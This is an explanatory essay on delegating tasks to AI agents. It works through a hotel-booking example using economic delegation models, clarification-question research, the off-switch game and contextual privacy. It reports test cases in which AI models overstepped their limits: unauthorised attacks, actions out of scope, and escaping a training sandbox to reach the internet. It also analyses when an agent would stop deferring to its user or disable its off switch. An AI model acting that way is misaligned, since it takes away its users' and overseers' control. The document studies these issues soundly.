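Economists usually start from a simple version of the problem in which the fact, θ, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The principal wants an action equal to θ, and the agent wants θ + b, where b is a constant bias that both know. If the agent takes action y, the principal loses (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss.

A principal who allows no discretion does best to fix the action at 1/2, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the agent always chooses an action that is too high by b, and the principal loses b².

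She can do better by permitting every action up to a cap c. The agent then takes θ + b when that is below the cap, and c when it is not. Its error is b for every θ up to c − b, and c − θ beyond that. Her expected loss is therefore b²(c − b) plus the integral of (c − θ)² from θ = c − b to θ = 1, which comes to:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the cap c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the loss is smallest at c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³. If b is 1/2 or more, the principal should fix the action at 1/2.

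Under the best cap, the agent hits the limit whenever θ is above 1 − 2b, and the average θ in those cases is 1 − b. The cap is therefore the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had hit it. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state this condition for a more general model and note that a larger bias lowers the cap. An agent whose interests are closer to the principal's should get more discretion, because the cap has less overshooting to prevent and the agent's knowledge is just as valuable.

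### The hotel agent's spending limit

Suppose the right amount for the user to spend on a room is anywhere from $120 to $220, depending on demand that night, and only her agent knows the amount. The agent tends to spend $20 more than that, perhaps because its operator earns a commission from hotels. The range is $100 wide, so b is 0.2 and the best cap is $200. When the right amount is below $180, the agent overspends by $20. When it is higher, the agent spends $200, which is at most $20 too much or too little and is right on average. If we measure the typical error as the square root of the average loss, the user is off by about $29 with a fixed price, $20 with no cap and $17 with the $200 cap.

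With a bias of $10, the best limit would be $210, and with a bias of $40 it would be $180. The user's reservation price of $260 does not affect the best limit, which depends on which prices are likely to be right and how far the agent overshoots. If she thought a night that justified $260 was at all likely, the range of likely prices would be wider and the limit higher.

She probably doesn't know the agent's exact bias, and setting the limit too loose can hurt her more than setting it too tight. If she sets it at $200 and the true bias is $10, the limit is $10 too tight, and her expected loss is 0.0100, compared with 0.0087 at the ideal limit of $210. If the true bias is $30, the same limit is $10 too loose, and her expected loss is 0.0567, compared with 0.0540 at the ideal limit of $190. Her expected loss rises about twice as much in the second case. If she thinks the two biases are equally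 likely, her best limit is just under $198, slightly tighter than the $200 that suits the average bias.

### When a single cap is best

The principal could also forbid some actions in the middle of the range. Suppose the user bans prices between $140 and $160. When the agent would have spent $145, it spends $140, and when it would have spent $155, it spends $160. These shifts cancel out, so the agent still overspends by $20 on average, and the amount it overspends by varies more. A cap works because it only lowers the agent's spending. A minimum price would achieve nothing, since this agent never wants to spend too little.

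The shifts cancel out because all prices in the range are equally likely. If high prices are much rarer than low ones, a gap moves the agent down more often than up and may be worth having. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao rule this out if the probability density of θ falls at a proportional rate no faster than 1/b. With a $20 bias, a single cap is still best if each extra dollar reduces a price's likelihood by less than about 5%. A smaller bias makes the condition easier to meet.

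In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) studied biases that vary with the fact and found that it is best to permit an interval of actions when the principal's and agent's preferences are aligned enough. An interval may not be best if the bias changes steeply with the fact. Ball and Gao cite earlier work by Melumad and Shibano in which the principal then does best to permit only two actions.

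A gap in the permitted actions may also help when the agent still has to find out the fact. In Ball and Gao's own model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into learning θ, which the principal cannot observe. If the bias is small, she should cap the action and forbid actions near the one the agent would take without looking. A hotel agent that had not checked the market would aim for about $190, so the user would ban prices around $190 and permit some on either side. An agent that guesses must then choose a price it likes less, which gives it a reason to check the market. For some costs of effort, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Without checking, an unbiased agent would choose the same action she would, so banning that action hurts her more. With an AI agent, the cost of looking falls mainly on the company that pays for the computing, and a ban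 on certain prices will encourage the agent to look only if the company or the training process responds to the ban.

### Hearing the agent's advice

The user could keep the decision and ask the agent what it knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this arrangement, which economists call cheap talk because the sender can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. If the user took the agent's reports at face value, the agent would report θ + b. She would learn to discount its reports, and it would inflate them further. They showed that the agent can credibly send only coarse messages, in which it in effect reports which interval θ lies in.

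With b = 0.2, the most informative conversation has two messages, "low" for θ below 0.1 and "high" for everything else. The principal responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, 0.05 or 0.55. An agent that sees θ = 0.1 wants an action of 0.3, halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent at the boundary and has no reason to lie on either side of it. An interval of width w adds w³/12 to the principal's expected loss, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. In the hotel example, the user hears "busy night" nine times out of ten and sets the price at $175 whenever that happens.

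The table gives the principal's expected loss under each arrangement.

| Bias b | No discretion | Principal decides after hearing the agent | Full discretion | Best cap, 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

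A principal does better to delegate the decision than to make it after hearing the agent's advice, as long as the conflict of interest, b, is below about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that delegation is better unless the conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

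The value of a cap depends on the principal keeping her word. If the agent books a room for $190, a user who knows its bias can work out that $170 would have been right. If she could then change the booking, the agent would expect her to and would choose prices with her correction in mind. Its choices would become messages, and it would have the same incentive to exaggerate as before. *Relational delegation* (2007) found that a cap is still best for small biases when the principal can commit herself only partly. A user can commit herself quite easily by putting a limit on a payment card and not changing bookings below it.

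### Formal and real authority

Many AI agents propose actions for the user to approve. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority that such a user might have. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what happens, which depends on who has the information.

In their model, the principal learns which option suits her best with probability E, and the agent learns which suits it best with probability e. If she is informed, she decides. If only the agent is informed, she does better to accept its proposal than to choose blindly, as long as their interests overlap enough. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the user looks into hotels herself for one booking in five, and the agent finds its preferred hotel 90% of the time. If she approves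 whatever it proposes for the rest, it effectively decides 72% of the bookings, and she keeps only formal authority over them.

Checking more often would give the user back some control, but in Aghion and Tirole's model it also weakens the agent's incentive to search, because the agent's findings matter only when she has none of her own. This problem is probably smaller with an AI agent, since a program does not search less thoroughly after its user overrules it, unless its training has this effect. However, the benefit of checking is harder to get, because the user has to know something about the alternatives, and she cannot learn about them from a confirmation screen that shows only the chosen hotel.

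### Announcing a standard in advance

A user who cannot examine the alternatives can still announce what she will accept. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much worse she can do this way than by searching herself. In their model, the agent examines n candidates, each drawn independently from the same distribution. Candidate i is worth xᵢ to the principal (the user) and yᵢ to the agent. The agent proposes one candidate, and the principal, who never sees the others, accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

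Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that the principal can always get at least half the expected value of the best of the n candidates by choosing a suitable threshold t and accepting only proposals worth at least t to her (or in some cases strictly more than t). This holds however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers, and she doesn't need to know the y values.

The proof relies on an older result about gambling. A gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must either take each prize or give it up for good, while a prophet sees them all in advance and takes the largest. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet, whatever order the prizes arrive in. If the hotel candidates are lined up from the agent's favourite to its least favourite, the agent proposes the first one that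 meets the user's standard, just as the gambler takes the first prize above the threshold.

To see where the half comes from, write x* for the value of the best candidate and set t at its median, so that at least one candidate clears the threshold with probability 1/2. Whenever that happens the principal gets at least t, which contributes t/2 to her expected value. She also gets whatever the accepted candidate is worth above t. For any given candidate, there is at least a 1/2 chance that no other candidate clears the threshold, and the agent must then propose this one if it qualifies. She therefore collects at least half of each candidate's expected excess over t, and together these excesses are at least as large as that of the best candidate. Adding the two parts gives:

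½t + ½E[max(x* − t, 0)] ≥ ½E[x*]

Half is a worst-case guarantee, and the user can often do much better. Suppose that ten hotels are each worth between $0 and $100 more to her than not travelling, with every value equally likely. If she searched herself, she would get $91 on average. An agent with exactly opposite tastes and no standard to meet would pick the worst hotel, worth $9 on average. If she announces that she will accept only hotels worth at least $77 to her, the same agent gets her about $78 on average, counting as $0 the 7% of cases in which no hotel qualifies. The median threshold from the proof, $93, would get her only $48 on average, because no hotel would qualify half the time. A user who knows something about the market should therefore calculate her own threshold.

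Kleinberg and Kleinberg obtain better guarantees under stronger assumptions. If the principal's values are statistically independent of the agent's, a threshold secures about 63% of what she could get by searching herself. If she can also see how much the agent gains from its proposal, she can demand more when it gains more, and the share approaches 74.5% as n grows. They also consider a case in which the options are known but the agent pays to check whether each is feasible, for example by contacting a hotel to ask about vacancies. The principal then ranks each option by x − c/p, where x is its value to her, c is the cost of checking and p is the chance that it is feasible. A hotel worth $60 with a 50% chance of a vacancy and a $5 cost of checking scores $50. A threshold on this score again secures at least half of what she could get by searching herself, after costs.

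The assumptions exclude some ways a real hotel agent could let its user down. In the main model, the agent must examine all n candidates, so it cannot stop after three and claim to have examined ten. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing n matters more to the principal than knowing the agent's gains, and a user can get n from the agent's search log. The user must also be able to judge a proposal when she sees it. She can easily judge price and distance, but she may not find out about noise until she has checked in. She also has to reject a hotel that falls just short of her standard, even when accepting it would be better than staying at home.

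### Agents that do not stay within their limits

In all of these models, the agent can only take actions in the permitted set. But an AI agent with a web browser and a payment method can often take actions that its instructions forbid, and tests in 2026 showed some of the most capable AI models doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The institute tested a pre-release version and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes continued after the testers had told it that anything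 not listed was out of scope. In some runs it noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had specifically forbidden it. The institute cautioned that awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of this behaviour.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, and OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two sets of tests measured different things. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so it rises with a model's skill as well as with its willingness to break the rules. None of these percentages measures how often the models disobey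 in general, or how often a booking agent would overspend.

Unclear limits may explain some of the failures. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The agents had live internet access in those tests, but OpenAI noted that nobody had told them exactly how they could use it. The institute identified this as a possible contributing cause. The testers had not fully written down the limit they had in mind, and users often don't either.

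OpenAI also found scope problems in a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in late September after planning to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, and that it had become less prone to giving up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The delegation models have no such trade-off, because an agent that tries harder in them only learns more about θ.

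Even rare breaches can cancel out the benefit of delegating. In the hotel example, the $200 cap cuts the user's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.029. But if the agent ignores the cap in one booking out of a hundred, and spends about $233 more than the right amount on that booking, the user is no better off than if she had named a fixed price. An agent that breaks its limits might also accept terms on her behalf or send her passport details to a stranger. The model can't represent these breaches because it measures the agent's actions only by price.

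Software-enforced limits are more dependable than instructions alone, but they can fail too. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Enforcement also covers only the actions someone thought to restrict. A card with a $200 limit would block a $240 room, but it might not stop the agent from booking refundable rooms at ten hotels.

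## Acting on incomplete knowledge of what the user wants

An agent that stays within its limits and has no interests of its own can still book the wrong room, because it may not know which room would suit the user best. Suppose the hotel agent earns no commission and aims only to do what is best for its user, who has asked for a conference hotel under $200 a night. A spending cap limits how much a wrong guess can cost her, but it doesn't make a wrong guess less likely.

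### Meaning, preferences and facts

An agent asked to book a conference hotel for under $200 may not know what the user means. "Conference hotel" could be the building where the talks take place or any hotel nearby, and "under $200" may or may not include tax. The agent may understand the request but not know the user's preferences, such as whether she would walk for twenty minutes to save $30. Or it may know what she wants but lack facts about the world, such as whether the street outside the hotel is noisy.

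Context often settles what a user's words mean. If a user asks for a room at the "conference hotel" and the conference website uses that name for one particular building, the agent doesn't need to ask which hotel she means. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines an underspecified request as one that, together with the available context, does not determine which actions the user intends. The same sentence can therefore be clear from one user and underspecified from another. When the context leaves a request unclear, the agent can usually resolve it with a short question, because the user knows what she meant.

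A user booking a hotel room may not know what she prefers. If she has never thought about how far she would walk to save $30, she can't give a reliable answer in the abstract. The agent may learn more from her past bookings or from her choice between two actual rooms. Asking her about facts such as vacancies and street noise usually wastes her time, since the agent can learn more by searching.

Agents can mistake information about the available options for information about what the user wants. An agent can learn from a hotel's page that late checkout is available, but not whether the user wants to leave late. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found this kind of mistake in agents that reviewed their own questions before asking them. In online shopping tasks, the agents withheld some useful questions because they treated the options on a product page as preferences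 the shopper had already stated.

### When a question is worth asking

The agent should ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the question. Suppose a refundable rate costs $20 a night more than a non-refundable one, and the agent is 85% sure the user wants the refundable rate. If she is staying for six nights, buying flexibility she doesn't want wastes $120, so booking without asking has an expected cost of 0.15 × 120 = $18. If a question costs her $5 worth of time and attention, the agent should ask. For a single night, the expected cost is only 0.15 × 20 = $3, so it should book without asking. For the six-night stay, the agent would have to be about 96% sure to justify not asking.

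Decision theorists call the general form of this rule the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to the user's wanting θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if she does. Acting now is worth:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Each possible answer y to a question q would change the agent's beliefs to b_y, so the question is worth:

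VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question's value exceeds that burden, the agent acts without asking. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same booking, even if the agent is very unsure what the user wants.

The simple rule assumes that the user's answer is always right. Suppose she misreads the question and answers wrongly one time in ten, and that the opposite mistake would also cost $120. The agent then has a 10% chance of error if it follows her answer, compared with 15% if it doesn't ask. Asking saves $6 on average, which barely covers the cost of the question.

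The agent can also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares this option with asking first. If the hotel allows free changes for a day and a change costs the user $8 worth of trouble, booking at once has an expected cost of 0.15 × 8 = $1.20, which is less than the $5 cost of asking. This assumes she notices the mistake. If she notices only half the time, the expected cost rises to $9.60 and the agent should ask.

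### Interruptions, habitual approval and irreversible actions

How much a question burdens the user depends partly on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research which found that task outcomes depended on the timing of interruptions and that people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. A question about refunds is less of a burden while the user is still typing her request than an hour later, when she is in a meeting.

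Pointless questions also tire users more than useful ones. Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 120 pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. In half the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. For these pairs, the annotators judged the conversation with less useful or harder-to-read questions more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. Usefulness mattered much more than length. This evidence is limited because the annotators read transcripts rather than having their own work interrupted. Extra questions can also hurt the agent's performance. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, irrelevant or unusable answers offset whatever the agent gained from asking more.

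A user who receives twenty confirmation requests a day may start approving them without reading. Her answers then carry no information, although the log still records her consent. Each unnecessary question makes her less likely to read an important one later. The rule for asking evaluates each question separately and omits this effect, so an agent that follows the rule will ask too often.

Acting too early on a vague request can lead to irreversible mistakes, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). Sometimes the agent can act reversibly, for example by holding a refundable room while it waits for an answer. Waiting also has a cost if other attendees' agents want the same room. If there is a 10% chance of losing it and the next best room is worth $60 less to the user, the expected cost of asking rises from $5 to $11, which is still less than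 the $18 expected cost of guessing in the six-night example.

### Assistance games

Besides answering the agent's questions, as in the rule for asking, the user can choose what to show it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The game begins with a random draw of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, choose their actions, a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming these as separate goals.

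Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from her behaviour, assuming that she acts as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way for her to act, and give an example with office supplies. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot initially considers every preference equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If she did so here, the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot learns that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a user who barely prefers one hotel to another helps her agent more by telling it that either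 will do than by clicking on her favourite.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with agency problems in economics, where human agents have desires of their own. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This argument applies less well to trained language models, since training can leave them with conflicting dispositions, as in Phelps and Ranson's shopping test.

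Assistance games are also hard to solve. The robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ, which greatly simplifies the problem. Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning at run time as generally intractable, and solves exactly only problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms that approach about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can do better in general unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Researchers have nevertheless moved beyond toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400 possible reward parameters in a Minecraft-like environment, compared with about ten or fewer in earlier studies.

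### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a simpler game to study when an agent would let a person stop it. The agent can bypass the user and act, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The user knows what the action is worth to her, while the agent has only a probability distribution over that value.

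Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent defers to a user who never makes mistakes, she permits the good action and stops the bad one, and deferring is worth 8. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, it is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Deferring is therefore better than acting as long as the user is wrong less than a third of the time. If the user is never wrong, deferring gains 4, which is the chance of a bad action (0.2) times the loss it would cause (20). The game applies the rule for asking but leaves out the burden of the question.

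Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational user, and that it gains whenever it thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad for her. But if the user wrongly blocks good actions with probability e, and the agent is certain that its action is worth 10, deferring is worth only 10(1 − e), so acting without deferring is better even when e is small. An agent therefore has a reason to accept correction from a user who sometimes errs only if it has some doubt about what she wants.

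People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the user approve an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 10 in the example above, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but permits the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.4. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is:

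Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which her probability of approval rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is most useful when the agent is unsure and her approvals closely follow the action's value.

Habitual approval is a different kind of error. Suppose the user approves a fraction h of requests without reading them and decides the rest correctly. Deferring to her is then worth 8 − 4h, which is never less than the 4 from acting without asking, so her habit alone doesn't make deferring the worse choice. But when h is 0.9, deferring gains only 0.4, and even a small burden from asking would cancel that.

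A developer can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty about what the user wants matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer to the user more and achieve less, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

An agent that defers to the user only while it estimates her error rate to be low will stop deferring if that estimate rises too far. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. The same reasoning could lead a highly capable agent to overrule an ordinary adult. A user who has not read a hotel's cancellation terms may well be a worse judge of the booking than her agent, and the agent would have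 to estimate how much worse to decide whether to defer.

The agent also needs accurate beliefs about the action. Suppose the true chances are still 80% good and 20% bad, but a faulty agent believes the action is 99% likely to be good. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will stop deferring once it thinks the user errs more than about 2% of the time. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that people need a shutdown button most when something in the system has gone wrong, so the button should not depend on an error-free prior or reward function. It calls for a small verified module that can override the agent, and for an agent with no incentive to remove that module. The paper considers this feasible within an assistance game and objects only to relying on the agent's uncertainty alone.

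*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result. In its version, the agent estimates the user's preferences from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences, but the proof does not show that uncertainty is sufficient.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the agent in their game can learn about the user's preferences only by watching whether she presses the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. The game also has only one user. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that having several principals makes the agent's task harder, because each may misrepresent their preferences to get more of what they want.

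How current language-model agents handle missing information depends on their training and the software around them, so finding out how they behave requires experiments. They do not normally calculate expected values to choose between acting and deferring.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested this with deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. They first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the researcher's final query contained information missing from the first. The first query often left out the time, place or other scope of the question (45% of the 176 pairs), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

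Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in questions from three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Another model scored the agents' reports on how well they met the needs stated in the complete question. Missing scope and blurred terminology lowered the scores significantly in most tests. Missing preferences usually had a smaller effect, often not statistically significant. This may be partly because only 150 of the altered questions tested preferences, compared with 477 for scope. Research questions also depend less on personal taste than hotel bookings do.

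Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing anything missing. When they noticed, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could get a well-sourced report on a question she hadn't meant to ask. Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing, perhaps because agents noticed only the more serious gaps. The agents also took fewer search terms from the user's question and used more that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had found, which suggests that they filled the gaps from their training.

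All three agents are built to deliver a report, which probably makes them less likely to ask the user questions. Two are fairly small models trained specifically for research, and the third is GPT-5.4 with search tools, so the results may not hold for the most capable agents of late 2026.

### Whether agents ask good questions

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra, on customer service and shopping tasks. Simulated users started with a vague goal and gave details only when asked. With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session. Zhang and colleagues then capped the number of questions and measured task success and the demand on the user's attention, a score that counts each question and adds more for those that are unnecessary or hard to read.

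| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the caps look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the score. Agents limited to one question got only about half of the improvement that asking could bring. A user who doesn't mind questions should therefore allow several, at least for tasks like these.

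The number of questions an agent asked was a poor guide to their quality. On telecom support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Even when agents could ask as many questions as they liked, they obtained on average only 31% of the roughly seven requirements withheld in each shopping task.

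*LHAW* (2026) found that agents working on longer tasks sometimes asked too much and sometimes too little. Among trials in which agents asked questions, an AI judge flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's for asking too much and 31% of the Gemini models' for asking too little. Across all models, it flagged 26% of these trials for asking too little, and 48% of those in which the agent failed the task.

Telling an agent to ask better questions has limited effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with two rewards, one based on whether the request was ambiguous and the other on how much the user's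 reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

Results for the value-of-information rule are mixed. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in the formula, and tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to their own tasks, it did not reduce the demand on users' attention, and the agents gained less from their questions. The adaptation may partly explain this. The rule also depends on the model's estimates, so a model that is wrongly confident about what the user wants will calculate that it doesn't need to ask.

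Memory helped more reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave agents an exact record of the user's earlier replies and had them check each new question against it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. The same check without the record made results slightly worse, because it removed good questions as well as bad ones.

All of these studies used simulated users or none at all, and the results depend on how readily the simulated users share information. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-6 Astra a single question and had it check that question against its memory. This raised its score by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody yet knows which kind of simulated user behaves more like real people.

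### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues' study of Reddit posts, counted complaints about both kinds of mistake. Of the 6,623 failures that users described, 276 involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and 81 involved an agent asking when it should have carried on. These counts don't show which mistake is more common. When Mittal and colleagues gave users in a follow-up study concrete examples of the failures, the share who had experienced each type was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

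The same users rated unnecessary requests for confirmation among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a five-point scale. They rated consequential actions taken without approval as both severe and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, but the ratings support asking before irreversible actions even when the agent is fairly confident. Acting first and relying on the user to correct mistakes works badly when she is unlikely to notice them.

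Asking better questions would not prevent many of the other failures. Agents ignored explicit instructions in 13% of the reported cases and departed from an expected or agreed course of action in another 11.5%. The wider group of failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of reports in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, perhaps because models got better at following instructions.

Rewriting the instructions was the most common change participants said they would make in their future use of agents, accounting for 36% of the measures they named. When an agent had exceeded its authority, they said they would restrict its permissions. One participant, who had discarded an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, now checks every change before accepting it and no longer trusts the agent's summary.

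## What the agent knows about its user and what it may reveal

An agent that asks its user good questions and remembers the answers gradually learns a lot about her. If it can also open her email and calendar, it will know things she never meant to tell it. The hotel agent needs some of this information to choose a room and has to give some of it to a hotel to book one. It therefore has to decide what to reveal in each message.

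### What a user model contains

An agent's user model is what it knows or infers about its user, whether or not this is kept in a separate file. For an agent built on a language model, it usually consists of the conversation so far, any saved notes and any documents the agent can open.

Stated facts are things the user has told the agent or that appear in her records, such as her passport number or her need for a step-free room. Inferred traits are conclusions the agent draws. It might infer from a monthly clinic appointment and two cancelled trips that she is chronically ill. She may not know the agent believes this, so she can't correct it if it is wrong, and nobody has marked it as confidential.

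Bargaining limits are facts that a counterpart agent could use to get a better deal, such as the user's reservation price, her deadline or her lack of alternatives. The user may state them or the agent may infer them, as with the $260 figure. The user might be happy to tell a colleague that figure, but not a hotel.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) sorts a user's data into three groups according to the task. Some data are unrelated to it, such as the user's employer when she is planning a holiday. Other data are related but unnecessary to share, such as the dates of past trips. The rest are useful to the other side, but the agent should share them only in a less detailed form. An insurer, for example, may need to know roughly what a customer's possessions are worth, but does not need a list of them. This last group is the hardest to handle, because the agent can neither share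 the data unchanged nor withhold them.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, the view that whether passing on information violates privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. When a patient tells her doctor about an illness, the doctor may tell a specialist, but he would breach the norms of medicine if he gave the same information to her employer. Dividing information into secret and public cannot capture this difference.

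Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters. When the hotel agent requests an accessible room, they are:

- Sender: the user's booking agent.
- Recipient: the hotel's agent.
- Subject: the user, because the information is about her.
- Type of information: her need for a step-free room.
- Condition of transmission: the hotel will use the information only to assign her a room. Nissenbaum calls this the transmission principle.

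This flow of information is appropriate, but changing one parameter can make it inappropriate. The hotel is entitled to the information, but it breaks the condition of sharing if it passes the information to an advertiser. If the need is that of a colleague sharing the trip, the information is about someone else, and the user's consent is no longer enough.

### Wheelchairs, clinics and price limits

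A hotel needs to know that a guest uses a wheelchair, and perhaps how wide the doors must be, but not her diagnosis. The case is harder if the hotel's agent asks for the diagnosis to choose the most suitable room, because the request sounds relevant. The booking agent can still give the hotel what it needs by describing the required room in more detail, for example by asking for a roll-in shower.

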